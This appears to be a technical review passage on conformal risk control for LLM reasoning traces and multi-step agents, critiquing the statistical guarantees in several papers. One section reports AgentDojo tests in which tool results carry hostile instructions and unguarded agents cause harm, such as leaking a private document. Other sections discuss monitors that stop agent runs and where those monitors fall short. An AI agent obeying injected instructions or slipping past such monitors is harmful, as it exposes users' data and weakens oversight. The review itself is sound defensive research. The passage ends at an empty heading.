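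Limits on output length may account for part of the gain, because a model that starts from a partial solution has less left to write. In all four successful repairs that Cheung and colleagues show, the attempt from the question alone hit a limit of 160 or 192 tokens.

Accuracy depended heavily on where CROP cut traces that contained an error and led to a wrong answer. When CROP cut at or before the first error, accuracy was over 20 points higher than with the full trace and almost 6 points higher than with the question alone. When CROP kept an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone. The failures that α permits can therefore make the second model less accurate than it would be without any reasoning.

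A model that continues from correct steps can also repeat the original mistake. In one trace, CROP kept 14 sound steps and removed the miscalculation 3 × 47 + 12 = 147. Llama-3.1-8B continued from those steps and made the same miscalculation. When given only the question, it reached the correct answer, 153. A model from the Llama family had also written the original traces, which may explain why Llama gained nothing from CROP on either dataset.

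### Why a better ranking can certify less

Researchers usually compare verifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. On GSM8K, the regression that combined the process reward model's score with other features had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.866 for the process reward model alone. But CROP kept only 63.1% of the steps with the regression and 81.7% with the process reward model alone. On ProcessBench, the verifier with the higher AUROC also kept fewer steps, but by a smaller margin.

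The position of a mistaken score within a trace affects CROP but not AUROC. If a verifier wrongly gives a high risk score to one sound step in a ten-step proof, CROP loses the whole proof when that step is the first, but only one step when it is the tenth.

Cheung and colleagues also prove that two verifiers with the same AUROC can certify different lengths. In their example, only the last step of a three-step trace is wrong. One verifier gives the steps risk scores of 0.7, 0 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both score the wrong step highest, so both have an AUROC of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, CROP keeps no steps with the first verifier and two with the second. The example depends on allowing only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, since a threshold of 0.75 would keep two steps with either verifier.

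The choice of thresholds may also have affected the PRMBench experiment. The process reward model had a higher AUROC than the regression on surface features (0.801 against 0.775), but CROP kept only 4.8% of the steps with it, against 16.2% with the regression. Only 0.6% of the stretches returned with the reward model contained an error, far below the permitted 5%, which suggests that the available thresholds, spaced 0.01 apart, were too coarse for its scores. The GSM8K comparison is more convincing because both verifiers had error rates close to the target there.

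### Stopping while the model is still writing

CROP runs only after the trace is complete, so the model generates steps that CROP then discards. Stopping the model mid-trace would avoid this, but it might seem to violate exchangeability, because the calibration traces all ran to the end and the new one would not.

Stopping generation early keeps the threshold valid, as long as the stopping rule only cuts the text short. A rule that reads each step as it appears and stops at the first score above the threshold returns the same steps as a rule that waits for the full trace and then cuts it at that point. The steps that the model never writes affect neither the returned steps nor their loss. The result is therefore a function of the full trace that the model would have written, which is exchangeable with the calibration traces.

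This argument requires each step's score to depend only on the text so far. Some of the regressions that Cheung and colleagues used don't meet this requirement, because their features include the total number of steps. The rule must also leave the model's next steps unchanged, so the argument doesn't cover a system that rewrites a rejected step or tries another branch.

Wang and colleagues developed a method that stops during generation, Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning. The model adds claims to a dependency graph, and after each addition the method scores the whole partial graph U:

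S(U) = 1 − σ(FU(U)) + λ|U|.

Here FU is the output of a small neural network, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and |U| is the number of claims. In this formula λ is a fixed penalty per claim rather than a threshold. The network's inputs describe the shape of the graph and summarise the claims' individual risk scores, which come from agreement between sampled answers. Generation stops when S(U) exceeds a calibrated cut-off, and the output is the last graph before the one that exceeded it.

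The printed formula conflicts with Wang and colleagues' description of FU as a measure of uncertainty that rises with the risk of a false claim. If FU rose with that risk, 1 − σ(FU) would fall, and riskier graphs would pass more easily. The formula makes sense if σ(FU) is instead the estimated probability that the graph contains no false claim. A reversed sign would make the output less useful but would not invalidate the guarantee.

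### No-false and no-miss targets

Wang and colleagues calibrate the cut-off for one of two targets, each to be met with probability at least 1 − α. The no-false target is an output with no false claims, and the no-miss target is an output with every true claim, possibly alongside false ones. In the example about 221, two true claims depend on a false factorisation, so a no-miss output would have to include that factorisation too.

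For the no-false target, the method looks at each calibration answer that contains a false claim and records the score of the first partial graph to include one. The cut-off is the α-quantile of these scores, so that only about a share α of such graphs would pass. The appendix mistakenly defines this quantile by counting from the largest score instead of the smallest. With 19 graphs and α = 0.1, this would set the cut-off at the second-largest score and let 18 of the 19 through. The published error rates are close to the target, so the experiments presumably used the correct version.

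For the no-miss target, the method records the score of the first partial graph that contains all the true claims and takes the (1 − α)-quantile of these scores.

Their proofs for both targets assume that S never falls as the graph grows, which they call the nested property. The network's part of the score can fall when the model adds a claim, and the penalty λ is meant to offset this. Let κ be the largest possible fall per added claim, over all questions and all ways of extending a graph. If λ ≥ κ, the penalty term raises the score with each new claim by at least as much as the network's part can fall, so S cannot fall.

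Nobody can compute κ, because it covers every question the model might face. Wang and colleagues instead measured the largest falls on their calibration questions and set λ at a high quantile of those falls. A new question could produce a larger fall, so the nested property remains unproved for the λ they used. Setting λ = 1 would be safe, because the network's part of the score lies between 0 and 1, so κ cannot exceed 1. But the score would then mostly count claims, and the method would stop after a similar number of claims on every question.

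The no-false guarantee doesn't need the nested property, because a method that outputs a false claim must have accepted the first graph that included one, and calibration limits how often that happens. Without the property, the no-miss guarantee can fail. The graph with all the true claims might score below the cut-off while an earlier, smaller graph scores above it, and the method would stop too soon. Calibrating on the highest score so far, instead of the current score, would solve this without any penalty, because a running maximum cannot fall.

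Wang and colleagues tested the method on MATH, GSM8K and a set of general-knowledge questions. The results below are averages over 100 random splits at α = 0.1.

| Dataset | No-false: success rate | No-false: claims kept | No-miss: success rate | No-miss: claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% | 89.4% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 92.1% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| General knowledge | 89.9% | 25.3% | 90.0% | 10.3% |

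The success rates are close to the 90% target, but the no-false outputs are short. On MATH, replacing the trained network's output with the highest risk score of any claim kept slightly more of the claims (35.7%) and raised the success rate to 94.2%. The network did better on the other two datasets.

Wang and colleagues introduced the no-miss target partly to avoid empty outputs like those of the ancestor-closed filter on the general-knowledge questions. No-miss outputs stay close to the original answer and contain an average of about 0.5 false claims each. On the general-knowledge questions, about a quarter of their claims are false. The target therefore suits a user who plans to check the answer and doesn't want to lose anything correct.

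### The reported gain in accuracy

Wang and colleagues report that the method improved reasoning accuracy by an average of 18.77%. For each of six combinations of model and dataset, they subtracted the share of right answers that the method made wrong from the share of wrong answers that it corrected, then averaged the six differences. The two shares have different denominators, so the result is not a change in accuracy. A model that was usually right could have a positive difference and still lose accuracy.

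For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the method corrected 43.21% of the wrong answers and turned 16.34% of the right ones wrong, a difference of 26.87 percentage points. These percentages match a split of 243 wrong and 257 right answers among the 500 questions. If that is the split, the method corrected 105 answers and made 42 wrong, so accuracy rose from 51.4% to 64.0%, still a substantial gain of 12.6 points.

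But the improvement came from rewriting as well as stopping. When the score crossed the cut-off, the model rewrote the current step and continued from there. The truncation argument doesn't cover this procedure, so the guarantee does not extend to the final answers. The experiment is still evidence that the score identifies steps worth rewriting.

### Stopping at a confident answer

Other methods stop the reasoning to save computation and certify only the answer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) stops when the model's confidence in its current answer passes an upper threshold, or when confidence is rising too slowly for the problem to look solvable. It chooses the thresholds on labelled examples to limit the rate of mistaken stops. Unlike CROP's loss, which can only rise with its threshold, this loss can rise or fall, because a model that continues past a right answer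 may end on a wrong one.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a stopping method that uses no calibration set. The method tracks a signal, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, and updates a running product that starts at 1. The product tends to grow when the signal stays above its recent trend. If the signal has no tendency to stay above that trend, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the method checks. With α = 0.05, the model stops and gives its answer when the product reaches 20.

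Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this method reached 57.4% accuracy with at most half the usual tokens. The best version of *Conformal Thinking* reached 44.1%, using 50 calibration examples for each combination. The gap was smaller, 56.7% against 54.5%, when both methods could stop only for a confident answer and not because a problem seemed hopeless. Lee and colleagues' bound limits false alarms about the signal, but a model can still settle firmly on a wrong answer.

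### Sound steps after the cut

Stopping at one point also discards later steps that don't depend on the error. In the garden example, with a cut-off of 0.35, the ancestor-closed filter keeps the sides of the garden and the cost of the fence. CROP with the same cut-off stops at the diagonal, which has a risk of 0.4, and keeps only the sides, because the fence cost comes later in the text. If the model had worked out the fence cost before the diagonal, both methods would return the same two claims. Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning has the same limitation even though it builds a graph, because it never resumes after the score crosses the cut-off.

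Stopping at the first error discards more usable steps on some problems than on others. Wang and colleagues examined 50 GSM8K answers and found that in 45 of them each step depended only on the step just before it. These answers have no separate branches, so stopping at the first error keeps everything the ancestor-closed filter could have kept. On MATH, however, replacing the graph with a chain generally reduced retention in experiments by Rubin-Toles and colleagues. A proof that treats several cases separately could lose even more, since an error in the first case would remove all the others.

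## Agents: treating the whole run as one example

A filter can delete a doubtful sentence before anyone reads it. An agent's steps are harder to undo, because some are actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and later steps build on the results. One option is to treat an agent's entire run as one example and calibrate on past runs. The developer then doesn't need to model the dependence between steps, because the steps inside a calibration example may depend on one another in any way.

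In their June 2026 preprint *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene argue at length for treating the whole run as one example. They define a run as the user's request, every action or tool call with the result it returned, and the final answer. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying split conformal prediction independently at each step gives no guarantee for the run.

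### From step scores to one decision

In ToolChain-CRC, each step j receives a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 while the agent is working. The score might be one minus the search tool's confidence in a document, or a flag for a failed tool call. Later, human auditors or automatic checks label the step, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound step. For a run of T steps, the scores combine into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

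The labels combine in the same way, so a run counts as a failure if any of its steps failed.

Suppose a customer asks an agent how much of a train fare the company will refund. The agent finds the booking (risk 0.02), looks up the refund policy (0.20), calculates the amount (0.05) and writes the answer (0.10). The combined score is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.33. If the agent looks up last year's policy by mistake, the second step fails, and so the whole run counts as a failure.

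The rule accepts a run if S is at or below a threshold λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by abstaining or passing the case to a person. The loss is 1 if the rule accepts a failed run, and 0 in every other case. For the refund run, the loss is 0 at λ = 0.30, where the rule intervenes, and 1 at λ = 0.35, where it accepts. Conformal risk control then uses the calibration runs to set λ as high as possible while keeping the risk bound at or below α. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.08, the rule may accept up to seven of them that failed, since (1 + 7)/100 = 0.08.

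The theorem is the conformal risk control theorem, with each complete run as one example. It assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable and that the loss on a run never falls as λ rises. The second assumption holds for this rule because raising λ can only turn an intervention into an acceptance.

The wrong policy may have caused the wrong calculation, and both may have caused a wrong answer, but the loss at each λ is still a single number for the whole run. So the developer doesn't need a dependency graph or a theory of how one failure leads to another.

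The formula for S would give the probability of at least one failure if the step scores were accurate probabilities and the steps failed independently. The guarantee holds without either condition, but the formula affects which runs the rule accepts. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each combine to 0.64, so a long run can get a high risk score even when every step has a low one. Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted average of the step scores. *TRACER* (2026), which proposes a run-level risk score without a conformal guarantee, relies on the maximum instead, on the grounds that a few critical moments cause most failures.

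### Failures before the final answer

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that existing methods usually judge an agent's confidence from its final action alone. Opoku and Banahene show what calibrating on the final answer can miss. Let A be 1 if the rule accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. The run fails if either V or U is 1, so its failure indicator is R = V + (1 − V)U. Multiplying by A and taking averages gives

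E[A·R] = E[A·V] + E[A(1 − V)U].

The first term on the right is the risk that calibration on the final answer controls. The second is the share of runs that the rule accepts and that end in an answer with no visible fault despite an earlier failure. Suppose the rule accepts 60 of 100 runs. Four of these have wrong answers, and another nine have acceptable answers based on the wrong document. As a share of all 100 runs, the risk measured on the final answer is 4%, but the risk for the whole run is 13%.

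Whether those nine runs should count as failures depends on the application. In the refund example, last year's policy might happen to give the right amount. The answer would then be like a true claim that has lost its support, which is acceptable under independent factuality but not under coherent factuality. A customer who only wants the amount may not care, but a company that must justify its decisions probably would.

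Strictly, only the loss has to cover the earlier steps, although Opoku and Banahene conclude that the risk score must. If a developer used a score based on the final answer but counted every kind of failure in the loss, conformal risk control would still keep E[A·R] at or below α. The rule would have to intervene more often, because the score would not show which runs had failed early.

### Accepted runs that are wrong

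The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong, not the share of accepted runs that are wrong. Suppose α = 0.05 and the rule accepts 200 out of 1,000 runs, and 50 of those 200 are wrong. Runs that are both accepted and wrong make up 50/1,000, or 5%, of all runs, so the rule meets its target. But the user sees answers only from accepted runs, and a quarter of those runs are wrong.

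Bai and Jin (2026) name both quantities in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. The marginal deployment risk, which ToolChain-CRC controls, is the expected loss from accepted cases, averaged over all cases, accepted or not. It suits a fixed limit on total expected harm. At α = 0.05, the expected number of accepted failures in 1,000 runs is at most 50, however many runs the rule accepts. The selective deployment risk is the average loss per accepted case. Bai and Jin recommend using it when every accepted case should be low-risk, and their procedure can control either risk. *LEC* (2025) also controls the error rate among accepted cases. On one set of questions with a 5% target, that rate averaged 4.97%, though the cases were single answers rather than agent runs.

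Lowering α does not reliably give the same result. If the rule accepts 20% of runs, a joint rate of 1% would mean that 5% of the accepted runs are wrong. But the stricter threshold also reduces the number of accepted runs, so the error rate among them may fall by much less than the joint rate.

### How ToolChain-CRC performed

Opoku and Banahene tested the method on streams of runs in which the second half was harder, with less reliable retrieval and, in some tests, noisier tools. The target was 8%. They compared a rule calibrated on the final answer, a rule that used only the prompt or the retrieval step, a fixed whole-run rule, and the full method, which adds weights for drift. The percentages below are the shares of second-half runs that were accepted but failed, with intervention rates in brackets where the paper's text gives them.

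| Test | Final answer only | Prompt or retrieval only | Fixed whole-run rule | Full ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% (56.8%) | – | 1.3% (64.3%) | 0.6% (67.7%) |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% (75.1%) | 5.0% (79.2%) | 0.4% (81.3%) | 0.3% (85.2%) |
| Retrieval from SQuAD | 31.7% (45.1%) | 0.1% (74.4%) | 0.0% (68.4%) | 0.0% (68.6%) |
| Question answering on SQuAD | 12.2% (58.8%) | 0.9% (77.6%) | 1.0% (55.0%) | 1.0% (58.1%) |
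| Live retrieval and tool use | 35.5% (56.4%) | 14.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% (86.4%) |

The intervention rates in the first two rows cover the whole stream, while those in the last row cover only the harder part. Opoku and Banahene don't give the number of runs for most of the tests, but they repeated the two simulations with 20 random seeds and found the same pattern.

The question-answering test is the most favourable to whole-run calibration, because the fixed rule intervened slightly less often than the final-answer rule and let through far fewer failures. In the simulations, the whole-run rules intervened more often and ended far below the 8% target, which suggests that they stopped more runs than necessary. In an ablation on the second simulation, most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run, which alone cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%. The drift corrections then reduced it to 0.2%.

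These results give little evidence about how the method would work with a real agent. The first two tests are simulations, and the next two run a scripted pipeline on SQuAD, a public set of reading-comprehension questions with source passages. The "live" test searches real passages and calls a counting tool, but it doesn't use a language model. The theorem also doesn't apply after the change, because the new runs don't resemble the calibration runs. The fixed whole-run rule had a rate of 22.9% in the live test, almost three times its target and worse than the rule based on the prompt and retrieval.

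The live test also shows the gap between joint and conditional rates. The full method accepted 13.6% of the harder runs. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all the harder runs, which met the 8% target, but about 40% of the accepted ones. Under the final-answer rule, about 81% of accepted runs were failures. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the runs, so at most 8.6% could succeed. The full method rejected most of the failures that the final-answer rule accepted, and it lost no more successes, since accepted successes made up about 8.1% of all runs under both rules.

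### Weighting past runs by similarity

To deal with drift, ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to the calibration runs that most resemble the current ones. It summarises each run as a list of numbers describing the request, retrieved documents, tool calls and answer. A calibration run's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the current run or group of runs, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1.

Concentrating the weight on a few runs reduces the amount of evidence. The effective sample size, n_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + wₙ²), measures this loss. Four runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4, but if one run has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, n_eff falls to about 1.9.

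The drift theorem allows for both the smaller sample and the remaining mismatch. With m candidate thresholds, the weighted calibration risk must be at most α − ε, where

ε = √(log(m/δ) / (2n_eff)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk on current runs is then at most α + L·W. Here W is the distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current ones, and L is an upper bound on how fast the risk can change with that distance.

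The live test had an average effective sample size of about 321. With 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, the sample-size correction ε would be about 0.109, which is more than the entire target of 0.08, so no threshold could satisfy the theorem. Reducing ε even to 0.08 would require an effective sample size of about 594. The 5.5% in the live test is therefore best read as an empirical result, not as one guaranteed by the theorem.

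The theorem also assumes that runs with similar summaries carry similar risks. If a pricing service starts returning wrong prices in the usual format, the summaries may hardly change while the failure rate jumps. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge this and describe the bound as a reporting tool. They estimate L from past data and replace W with the distance between the average summaries, which is never larger than W and can be zero for two quite different sets of runs. In their audit, the estimated margin for drift and sample size was 0.675 after the change, far too large to give a useful bound on the risk. The measured rate of accepted failures was only 0.3%, but the method intervened in 97.7% of the runs.

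### An alarm during the run

Waiting for the final answer wastes time if an early step has already failed, so ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm. Like the early-stopping method of Lee and colleagues, it keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each step multiplies the product by

exp(η(R − α) − ψ),

where R is the step's measured risk, η sets how strongly the product reacts, and ψ is a correction. The method fixes η and ψ before it observes the step. The alarm goes off when the product reaches 1/δ. If ψ is large enough that the expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever the risk is acceptable, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ. For a strict limit on task errors, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a separate calibration step.

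The bound covers false alarms but doesn't limit how many bad runs the alarm misses. It also requires measuring each step's risk while the agent is running, but audited labels usually arrive later. If the alarm uses raw risk scores instead, the bound applies to those scores and not to actual failures.

A single failed step cannot set off the alarm when δ is smaller than α. For example, if acceptable operation allows a step to fail with probability 0.08, an alarm after every failure could be false 8% of the time, but a δ of 0.05 permits only 5%. The alarm is therefore better suited to detecting a pattern of failures over many steps or runs than one serious mistake in a short run. Opoku and Banahene's experiments do not test the alarm.

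### Counting harm done before the agent stops

ToolChain-CRC assigns a loss of 0 to every run in which it intervenes. This makes sense if the only danger is a wrong answer, because the user never receives it. But if the agent emailed a private document at step 3 and the system intervened at step 5, the run still gets a loss of 0 even though the harm has already happened.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that includes such harm. The system scores each action before the agent carries it out, and stops the agent at the first action whose score exceeds λ. The loss is 1 if any harmful event from a list fixed in advance occurred before that point, even if the agent later repaired the damage. A higher λ lets the agent go further and cannot undo an event, so the loss never falls as λ rises, as with CROP's stretches of reasoning. Opoku and Banahene's theorem allowed for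 an added error when λ is restricted to a finite list. The proof in *G-CARB* shows that there is no such error if the list includes a setting that blocks every action.

They tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some tool results contain hostile instructions. They recorded 984 complete runs for each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, then randomly split the runs into calibration and test halves 200 times. Without a safeguard, harm occurred in 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 test runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 test runs. At α = 0.05, the method reduced these rates to 3.5% and 4.1%.

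At that α, the method stopped about half of the Qwen2.5 runs and 99% of the Qwen3 runs. The scoring rule used only some of the earlier records, chosen with a dependency graph, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. With the random selection, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks without interruption, compared with 43.6% when runs could not be stopped.

The same experiment illustrates why the run is a better unit than the step. Yu and colleagues also calibrated a rule on a per-action rate, the harmful event divided by the number of actions taken. At α = 0.05, this rate was 2.7% for Qwen2.5, but harm occurred in 13.3% of runs, the same as with no safeguard. One harmful action among 20 gives a rate of 5%, however serious that action is.

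These tests randomly split one set of recorded runs into calibration and test runs. The split makes the two groups exchangeable by design, so the tests show the method under favourable conditions. Yu and colleagues' list of harms relies on exact matches, so it could miss a paraphrased leak, and it has not had an independent audit. The recorded runs are valid evidence only if the safeguard doesn't influence the agent before stopping it, since a warning or a retry would change the run.

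### Other guarantees based on complete runs

Before these two methods, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal calibration to whole runs of robots that plan with a language model. At each step, the model assigns a confidence to each of several possible actions, and the robot keeps those at or above a cut-off. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose. Calibration uses one number per task, the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. A cut-off at or below this number keeps the correct action at every step, so the robot can apply the cut-off one step at a time and the guarantee still covers the whole task.

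This design also accounts for how a robot's actions change what it sees next. In the calibration tasks, every action is correct. A new task stays on the same path as long as the options include the correct action and the person chooses it, so only the first time the options leave it out matters. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate human help. The robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with other methods.

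For a system that can attempt a task several times, *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a request and a series of complete agent runs as one example, and selects enough runs for the set to contain a successful one at the chosen rate. Someone still has to identify the successful run, and the approach suits tasks that an agent can repeat without side effects. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) calibrates on failed runs to produce a set of steps that contains the decisive error, the earliest one from which the system could not recover. This helps a developer find the cause of a failure but doesn't prevent the failure.

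Other methods stop runs that seem likely to fail, and calibrate to limit how many successful runs they stop. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sets its alarm threshold on successful runs, with a 10% limit on false alarms. On τ²-Bench, one of its benchmarks, a typical setting caught 83.7% of the failures with false alarms on 8.8% of the successful runs. But 25 of the 48 monitors tested never raised an alarm, so they met the limit without catching any failures.

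Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, check an agent after each of its first six rounds, using a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. A successful run is kept only if it passes every check, and the share kept can't be calculated from the checks' individual pass rates. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the six thresholds jointly by measuring how many complete runs pass all the checks. With 800 runs for each combination of model and environment and a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, the method reduced generated text by 60.2% in the best case.

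One way to get a formal guarantee is to fix the thresholds and test them once on new runs. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 98% of successful runs pass the checks takes about 149 successful runs, even if the checks reject none of them. Raising the pass rate to 99% at the same confidence takes about 299. A marginal conformal guarantee at 98% would need only 49, but it would not give 95% confidence that the thresholds in use achieve that rate.

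## Agents: combining guarantees for separate steps

A developer can't calibrate on complete runs without collecting them, which may be impossible if the search tool, the classifier and the planner come from three suppliers. Each supplier might certify its own component and release only a certificate or a log of passes and failures, without the underlying scores. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives this as the main reason for certifying steps separately.

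An agent must also decide whether to take each action before the rest of the run exists. This alone doesn't require a separate guarantee for each step, because a developer can calibrate one rule on whole runs and apply it one step at a time. But someone about to approve a payment may want a guarantee for that step. If they also want to know how often the whole run will succeed, the difficulty is combining the guarantees for its steps.

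### The union bound and the product bound

Suppose that each of 20 steps succeeds in 99% of runs, and that a run succeeds only if every step does. If no two steps fail in the same run, 20 × 1% = 20% of runs fail and 80% succeed. If all the steps fail in the same 1% of runs, 99% succeed. If the steps fail independently, the success rate is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and the success rate is much higher only if steps often fail in the same runs.

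The worst case follows from the union bound. Let Eₖ be the event that step k fails, and let αₖ be the limit that its certificate places on the probability of Eₖ. For K steps,

P(at least one step fails) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(E_K) ≤ α₁ + … + α_K.

The sum counts a run once for every step that fails in it, so it counts each failed run at least once. This holds no matter how the steps depend on one another.

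To promise that 90% of runs succeed, the developer can divide the permitted 10% failure rate equally among the 20 steps, which gives each step α = 0.005 (a Bonferroni correction). Because n examples cannot support an α below 1/(n+1), every step needs at least 199 labelled examples. With exactly 199, the cut-off is the largest calibration score, so a single odd example can determine it. The same 199 runs can supply examples for all the steps, but experts would still have to label 3,980 steps.

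Multiplying the success rates gives a slightly better bound, but it needs a stronger guarantee. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × …

If each step fails with probability at most αₖ given that all earlier steps succeeded, all K steps succeed with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_K). An ordinary conformal guarantee averages over all cases, including those in which an earlier step failed, so this bound may not hold. Suppose step 1 fails in 10 of 100 runs and step 2 fails in a different 10. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the product is 81%, but both steps succeed in only 80 runs. This is because step 2 fails in 10 of the 90 runs in which step 1 succeeds, which is 11.1% rather than 10%.

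A developer could obtain the stronger guarantee by calibrating each step on fresh runs that had not failed before that step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that such runs become scarce in long tasks. If every step had a 10% chance of failing after a clean start, only about 13.5% of runs would reach step 20 without a failure. The gain is also small. For a 90% run guarantee over 20 steps, the product bound allows an α of about 0.00525 per step instead of 0.005, which reduces the minimum number of calibration examples from 199 to 190.

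### One threshold for every step

A developer who has complete runs for calibration can avoid dividing the error level among the steps. The developer takes the worst score from each run and uses those scores to choose a single cut-off for all the steps. A run's worst score is within the cut-off exactly when every step's score is, so the guarantee for the worst score covers all the steps at once.

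Ren and colleagues' robot planners work this way, using the model's lowest confidence in a correct action as the worst score. In one of their examples, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes up to four actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's probability for each letter is its confidence in that action. If its confidence in the correct action is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 at the three steps of a task, the task's score is 0.4. A cut-off of 0.35 keeps the correct action at every step, but a cut-off of 0.5 removes it at the second.

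Ren and colleagues also adjust for random variation in which tasks are sampled for calibration. With 400 calibration tasks and a nominal target of 90%, the true rate of keeping the correct actions is at least about 86% with 99% confidence. A developer who wants a true rate of at least 90% with the same confidence therefore has to set a nominal target above 90%.

The minimum number of calibration tasks no longer grows with the number of steps. A 90% target requires at least nine, whether each task has two steps or 20. The single cut-off's advantage over equal division depends on how the scores vary together. If all 20 scores in a run rise and fall together, the single cut-off is at the 90th percentile of each step's scores, while equal division would put it at the 99.5th. If the scores are independent and have the same distribution, the single cut-off is at about the 99.47th percentile, so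 the two methods hardly differ.

The scores also have to be on comparable scales. Suppose one tool's risk scores often reach 0.8 on sound outputs, while another tool's outputs are usually wrong when their scores exceed 0.1. The first tool will determine most of the worst scores, and the shared cut-off will be far too loose to catch the second tool's errors. The guarantee still holds for the run, but the second tool's prediction sets will contain many wrong options. Converting each tool's scores to percentiles, computed from separate data, would reduce the problem.

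The 2023 robot experiments measured how much help the planners of that time needed, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They covered simulated and real robots and several kinds of ambiguous instruction, including unclear locations, quantities and personal preferences.

### A test on a text pipeline

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the worst-score method to a pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links each one to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it a type such as person or organisation. Kotte presents using the single worst score as new for pipelines with several stages, but Ren and colleagues' use of the lowest confidence is the same method with the sign reversed.

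The table shows the share of test sentences on which all three stages were within their cut-offs, averaged over five random resamplings.

| Target | Each stage calibrated at the full α | α divided equally | One cut-off (PASC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

These results don't fit the theorem well. With 1,000 calibration sentences and a 90% target, the expected rate should lie between 90% and 90.1% unless some scores are tied. Ties could explain the 96.4%, but they cannot explain the 76.6% at the 80% target. The theorem applies at every α, so a difference between the calibration and test sentences is a more likely cause of that shortfall than the one Kotte gives, which is that the single-threshold design is better suited to small values of α. One of his checks supports this. At a 95% target, the name-finding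 stage reached 90.6% on the actual test set, but averaged 95.0% when he pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them at random.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how errors build up over several stages, because the two stages other than name-finding hardly affected the result. At the 90% target, separate calibration gave a joint rate of 86.5%, and the name-finding stage alone had a rate of 86.0%. With all three methods, every failure was among the 20% of sentences with the highest name-finding scores.

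A more basic problem is that Kotte defines each score using the probability of the label the model predicted, not the correct label. A stage therefore passes when the model is confident, whether or not it is right. When Kotte moved the pipeline from news text to tweets, PASC's rate rose to 100%, which means only that the models were confident enough about every tweet. These percentages don't measure correctness, though the theorem would support a claim about it if the scores used the correct labels.

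Kotte also built synthetic pipelines of up to six stages from the real pipeline's scores. When each stage was calibrated separately at 90%, the joint rate fell to about 53% at six stages, close to 0.9⁶, while PASC kept the joint rate near its target. He expects the method to work for agents but did not test it on one.

### Stages that are already fixed

Li considers the opposite situation, in which suppliers have already trained and calibrated each stage and nobody can recalibrate them together. The test case is a two-stage system for detecting attacks on computer networks. A language model first assigns traffic to one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service. A second classifier then identifies which of four variants the attack is. Li calibrated each stage at α = 0.05, so the union bound guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 90%.

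At the first stage, the conformal method returns a set of possible categories, and the system runs the second stage for each one. This matters for the guarantee because, if the system followed only the most likely category, the second stage could miss the correct category even when the first stage's set contained it.

Across the 12 combinations of six language models and two datasets, the prediction sets contained the correct label at both stages in 92.7% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. The lowest rate was 89.4%, slightly below the target, which can happen because the guarantee is on the average. The results exclude a third dataset because none of the models could learn to tell its attack variants apart.

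The prediction sets almost always contained one label or none, so an error was usually an empty set, which an operator can see. Following only the most likely category raised the average rate to 94.3%, though without a guarantee. The models were accurate enough that the calibrated cut-off removed some correct answers.

The certificates depended heavily on the kind of traffic. Li took first-stage classifiers trained and calibrated on one dataset and ran them on the other. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, not one of 2,000 prediction sets contained the correct category, even though the most likely category was correct in up to 78% of cases. The models had assigned probabilities near 100% on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very high cut-off. For one model, a category needed a probability of 98.8% to be kept, but the correct category never received more than 86.6% on the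 new traffic. In every combination, at least 95.7% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the change without labels.

### Auditing the combined pipeline

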